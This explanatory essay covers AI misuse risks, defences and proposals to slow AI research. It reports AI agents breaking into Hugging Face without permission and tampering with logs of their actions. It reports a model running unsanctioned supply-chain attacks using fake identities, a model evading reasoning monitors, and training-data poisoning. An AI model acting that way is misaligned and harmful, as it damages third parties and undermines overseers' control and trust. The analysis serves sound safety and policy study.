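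Researchers have to study the steps towards an attack instead. The most careful public test is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

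The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people finished to conclude that AI made no difference. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. It also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

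The estimate for the three central tasks together was about 1.3. If it applied to the invented example, expected deaths would rise from 100 to about 130 a year. The trial makes a tenfold increase unlikely for these models, these tasks and these beginners, but is consistent with a modest increase.

The novices' difficulties help explain the gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups said YouTube was their most helpful source, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. A laboratory beginner also gets slower and less reliable feedback than a programmer, since a mistake may not show until cells die days later.

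The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to hide. But someone planning an attack might have more than eight weeks, more training or a stronger model.

Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to meaningfully help a sophisticated person do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be sure this is true of its current ones. It has therefore put tighter restrictions on models such as Fable 5. Its uncertainty is about what the models can do, and isn't evidence that anyone has used one to make a weapon.

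Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could help either medicine or weapons development. One researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters limited that work to the company's weakest class of models, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system.

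Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude. But the cases show a limit of the trial with novices, which could miss much of the extra risk if the few people capable of an attack are mostly experts. An experienced virologist already knows how to handle cells, so AI may help most with planning, analysis and writing. AI can also speed up an expert's work without making success more likely, and nobody has published a comparable measure of how much it changed either the speed or the chance of success in these cases.

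### When nobody tried to attack

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, so the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, does not count as misuse. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents and meant them to work separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

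OpenAI had asked the agents to demonstrate hacking skills, but not to attack Hugging Face. The number of people trying to harm Hugging Face, as counted in the formula for misuse, was therefore zero. The harm is better described by the number of agents at work, the chance that they go beyond their instructions, and the damage when they do.

Wider use also increases this kind of harm, because more agents are running. If one task in a million led to a serious incident, ten million tasks a day would produce ten incidents a day. The effect of greater capability is harder to predict. A better agent might follow instructions more reliably, which would make incidents less likely, but it could do more damage when it failed to follow them.

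People may still be responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Khaama Press reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the accusations. The legal question is whether the company was careless, not whether it used AI as a weapon.

The incident is also evidence about misuse, because it showed that a group of agents could break into a real company. A criminal who could direct such a group would have much of the same ability. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that more capable agents of this kind could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast about agents that nobody is directing, and it shouldn't count as measured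 harm from either category.

Some cases fall between the two. A person might tell an agent to make money and not care how, and the agent might commit fraud that its owner never specifically requested. It would be hard to say whether the harm came from the instruction or from the agent's choice of method.

### Attacks on training data

The data loop gives people another way to do harm, because some of the users a developer learns from may be dishonest. Someone could leave false feedback on a model's answers or publish false documents for a developer to collect. If the next model learned the falsehood, it could repeat it to everyone who asked about that subject. In the formula, wide use would then raise the damage from a single success.

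Coordinated false ratings all push in the same direction, so collecting more data doesn't correct them unless the extra data is honest.

The amount of false feedback needed depends on how much genuine feedback a developer has on the same subject. Users of Meta's chatbot left about one heart per 1,000 messages. At that rate, if 1% of a million messages concerned a specialised subject, that subject would receive only about ten hearts, and 11 false ones would outnumber them. With a hundred times as many users, the subject would receive about 1,000 genuine hearts, and the same 11 false ones would have little effect.

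Growing use therefore protects users better on common subjects than on rare ones. Even a huge product gets some questions from only a few people, and a false answer to one of them, such as bad advice about an unusual medicine, could be dangerous. An A/B test might not reveal the problem, because the new model would behave normally in nearly every conversation.

Some training methods would also amplify the effect of a few false reports. When NVIDIA used four employees' bad experiences as patterns for artificial training data, each experience shaped more than a thousand examples on average. A false report could have the same influence if it passed the checks.

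Whether a larger training collection makes it harder to plant a false belief depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the documents or a fixed number. If one document in 10,000 had to be false, an attacker would need 100,000 false documents in a collection of a billion and a million in a collection of ten billion. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker needs no more documents for the larger collection. Which case applies may differ between a broad belief, which many genuine documents would contradict, and an obscure one that hardly anyone has written about.

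Dohmatob and colleagues' finding about 1% artificial data concerns a general loss of accuracy in simplified systems, while a deliberate attacker would usually want to cause one particular error and leave everything else intact. The finding therefore doesn't show how much data an attacker would need.

Fields with automatic checks are again easier to protect. If someone recommends a false fix for a program, a good test can reject it before training. For a medical claim or a company's reputation, the developer may have little evidence beyond other people's opinions, which an attacker can imitate. Learning from real outcomes would help only if the records were genuine. If an agent learned from a supplier's reports about its own reliability, for example, the supplier would have a reason to lie.

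## Whether safeguards and defenders keep pace

Better models help both attackers and the people who protect computers, money and public health. Whether faster progress favours attackers depends largely on how much of the defenders' work AI can speed up, which differs between fields.

Chan and colleagues distinguish digital work from physical work. In computer security, attack and defence both consist largely of reading and writing code, so both could move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a released virus spreads on its own, while people still have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

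Suppose designing a vaccine takes two months, and testing, making and distributing it takes another ten. An AI that makes the design stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 10.2. An outbreak that doubled every month would grow more than a thousandfold in that time.

Before the release, the attacker also has to do slow physical work to produce the virus in a laboratory. The 2025 trial found no clear sign that AI helped more novices complete the central tasks. The imbalance is therefore greatest after an outbreak starts, which is a reason to prepare defences in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures now and warn that models able to help with biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards.

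### Finding flaws and repairing them

Computer security is the best test of the optimistic view, because AI now finds software flaws in large numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work. It found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). It also wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the core, or kernel, of the widely used Linux operating system. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote exploits for 166 with the same testing system.

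Those 948 exploits would also have been useful to an attacker. Finding flaws helps defenders only if they repair them before attackers exploit them, and the evidence on repairs is less clear. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began adding fixes soon after it received the reports. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, while work on other fixes continued. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites one report that the owners had patched everything, and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million. Some of the confusion may come from counting patches OpenAI has written as patches the maintainers have adopted.

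The cost works out to about $1,300 per issue. A large software company can easily afford that, but so can many governments and criminal groups.

None of these figures measures how long a fix takes to reach users' computers. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, check that the patch doesn't break anything else and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install it. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and people can repair 60, the backlog grows by 40 a week. If AI doubles both rates, the backlog grows by 80 a week, even though defence has sped up as much as attack.

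The backlog might eventually shrink, because a program contains a limited number of serious flaws and each one that defenders remove is gone for good. This is the best argument that AI will favour defenders in the long run. The argument is weaker if programmers use AI to write new code, with new flaws, faster than anyone can check it.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human procedures could slow defenders even in computer security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to disconnect old systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor properly. Many organisations are far from meeting this standard. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that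 after an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day.

For now, AI seems to have sped up finding software flaws more than repairing them everywhere they occur. That helps defenders of well-maintained software such as Firefox, but it also helps attackers who target organisations that are slow to install updates.

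### The months before a capability spreads

Defenders have some time to prepare because the strongest models usually run on their developers' own computers. A developer can monitor such a model, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up these options permanently, because anyone can copy the model, run it in private and remove its safeguards. Publication also benefits users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change.

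In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much time this gives defenders. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

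The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that wasn't among the best even at release, so its lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months.

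V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers. It occasionally refused a task, and they asked again. A long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

If the pace of AI progress doubles, the same lag in months means twice as large a gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, so a six-month lag is a gap of about 7 points. At double the pace, it would be about 14 points. The ECI measures general ability, so it is only a rough substitute for hacking skill.

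| Case | Time until open-weight models match a new capability | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 6 months | 7 |
| Leaders' pace doubles; open-weight models stay six months behind | 6 months | 14 |
| Leaders' pace doubles; open-weight models stay seven points behind | 3 months | 7 |
| Leaders' pace doubles; open-weight models keep their old pace | 18 months, after a year | 21, after a year |

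In the second case, defenders have as long as before to prepare for any particular capability, but attackers gain new capability twice as fast. If a hospital needed a year to replace an old computer system, attackers' tools would improve by 28 points in that time instead of 14. In the third case, the hospital would also have half as much warning.

The last case is much better for defenders. It could happen if the leaders' research loops speed up and little of what they learn leaks out, although distillation would help their rivals catch up. The lag has narrowed since 2025, which makes this case less likely. But in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. This evidence is mixed and covers only a few models, so it can't establish which case is most realistic.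 Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block attempts to develop exploits, so if open-weight models catch up, their safeguards are unlikely to compensate.

### Who gets to use Astra's hacking skills

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

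OpenAI therefore released the model widely but restricted what most people could do with it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review code for security problems and patch them, but refuses to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

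OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions on security work, while Red gives them specialised models for tasks such as testing exploits. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and monitors how they use the models. Individual members have also needed a hardware security key since September.

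When asked for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests from ordinary users and 2% from Blue members. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of such requests from Red members. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly answers the complaint. In the company's own tests, Blue access let Astra complete every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The complaint is stronger for defenders who need a working exploit, for instance to convince an employer that a flaw is urgent. Cost is another barrier. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

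Outside testers confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had hacking abilities worth restricting. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target. It was also barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52% against 51%, which helps organisations that watch their networks closely.

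In December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, TRT Haber reports. AISI had expected to use the network as a test for several months.

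AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter ones. The National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team, but it thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Because the safeguards were switched off, the test is a reasonable preview of what an open-weight model with the same ability could do. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027. That gave defenders one to four months from the date AISI published its results. They may well have longer, because AISI cautions that the lag may not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

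### Learning from misuse

Use also improves defence, because the developer learns from each attempt at misuse. In this defensive loop, a developer detects misuse, turns it into training examples and tests, and releases a model or filter that resists similar attempts. Attackers then try something else, and the developer learns from that too.

OpenAI built some of Astra's training exercises from records of real cybersecurity use and tested the model against tricks that had defeated earlier models. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions), 0.21% of attacks succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

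Stronger safeguards can make a model less useful. On prompts about severe biological dangers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, but refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. This may be a good tradeoff, though researchers doing legitimate work, such as developing vaccines, could have more of their requests refused.

Safeguards that very rarely fail are not enough by themselves, because a user can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that hosts its model can notice the failed attempts and ban the account. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers risky.

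Through this loop, the developer learns only from misuse it can see and recognise. OpenAI's threat model includes people who divide an attack into harmless-looking steps across several accounts, products or tools, and attackers who take over a trusted defender's account. Harmless-looking conversations also hid the dating-app fraud described earlier.

A developer can no longer monitor users who switch from its model to an open-weight one. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that safeguards are deterring attackers or that attackers have moved elsewhere. The developer would need outside evidence, such as investigations of break-ins, to tell which.

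Developers can also learn from incidents involving harm that nobody requested. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. In tests without special instructions about its limits, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside its permitted targets 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The failure rate fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400.

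AISI's simulations show how much such results depend on the test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave Astra a security exercise and observed whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and slipped malicious code into shared software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

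OpenAI had found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authority. That finding and AISI's could both be correct, since they come from different situations and AISI had turned off the filters that block such attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI based its tests on previous incidents and considers the tests useful, but says that detecting new kinds of failure remains unsolved. The defensive loop is similarly good at stopping known attacks from working again, but much worse at anticipating new ones.

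Monitoring could also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write as they work. When testers instructed Astra to evade these monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed.

### Watching and slowing the research loop

If defenders can't speed up enough, governments or companies could try to slow the feedback loops or at least measure their speed. Most current proposals concern the research loop and wouldn't require the public to use AI less.

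Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making leading developers report standard measurements. These would include the share of research contributions AI produces, the pace of algorithmic improvement, and how the research budget is split between staff, experiments and AI workers. The budget figures would help fill the gap in estimates of the research loop's strength. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal systems.

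Besides reading reports, independent evaluators could test a model before a company's own staff begin using it, or work inside the company permanently, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can reveal, but Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking most of it. A confidential report could let a regulator check the evidence without making the details public.

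Pacing agreements would go further by restricting progress itself. They might limit how much capabilities could rise in a given period, or require a company to have working safeguards before it expanded its automated research. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research work in data centres. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed embedded evaluators, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supported. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic mostly covers the months before this call, so it can't show whether the call had any effect.

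Existing law does little of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with its AI Act. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to measure. A company could therefore comply fully without regulators learning much about whether its research was accelerating.

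### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI progress would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. Chan and colleagues accept that faster progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. It could also speed up safety research and produce better tools for defenders. A limit on automated AI research would do less harm if it did not restrict other uses of existing models, but patients would still wait longer for any treatment that required a better model to develop.

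Slowing down is also much less useful if rivals don't slow down too. Suppose the leaders gain 14 points a year and open-weight models follow six months behind. A capability 14 points beyond today's best model would reach the leaders in a year and the public in 18 months. If the leaders alone halved their pace, they would need two years to reach it. If open-weight developers kept up their old pace, attackers would still have the capability in 18 months, and defenders would lose their six-month head start.

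This example assumes that the followers don't depend on the leaders. If they rely heavily on distillation and published research, they would slow down too, giving defenders some time. A broad agreement would be more reliable, but each participant would need a way to check that the others weren't secretly continuing. Chan and colleagues recommend developing such methods now, before any agreement exists.

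Controls can also concentrate power. A government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. Staged access also lets the company that owns the most powerful hacking tool decide who counts as a trusted defender. But uncontrolled acceleration could concentrate power too, by giving one company or state abilities nobody else could match. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of technology can help preserve checks on power. Open-weight models may therefore reduce the danger of concentrated power, even as they increase the danger from misuse.

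President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports. Self-policing avoids giving the government a power it might abuse, and companies can let evaluators in without waiting for a law. But Anthropic took part in METR's assessment voluntarily, and a company that expected a worse result could refuse.
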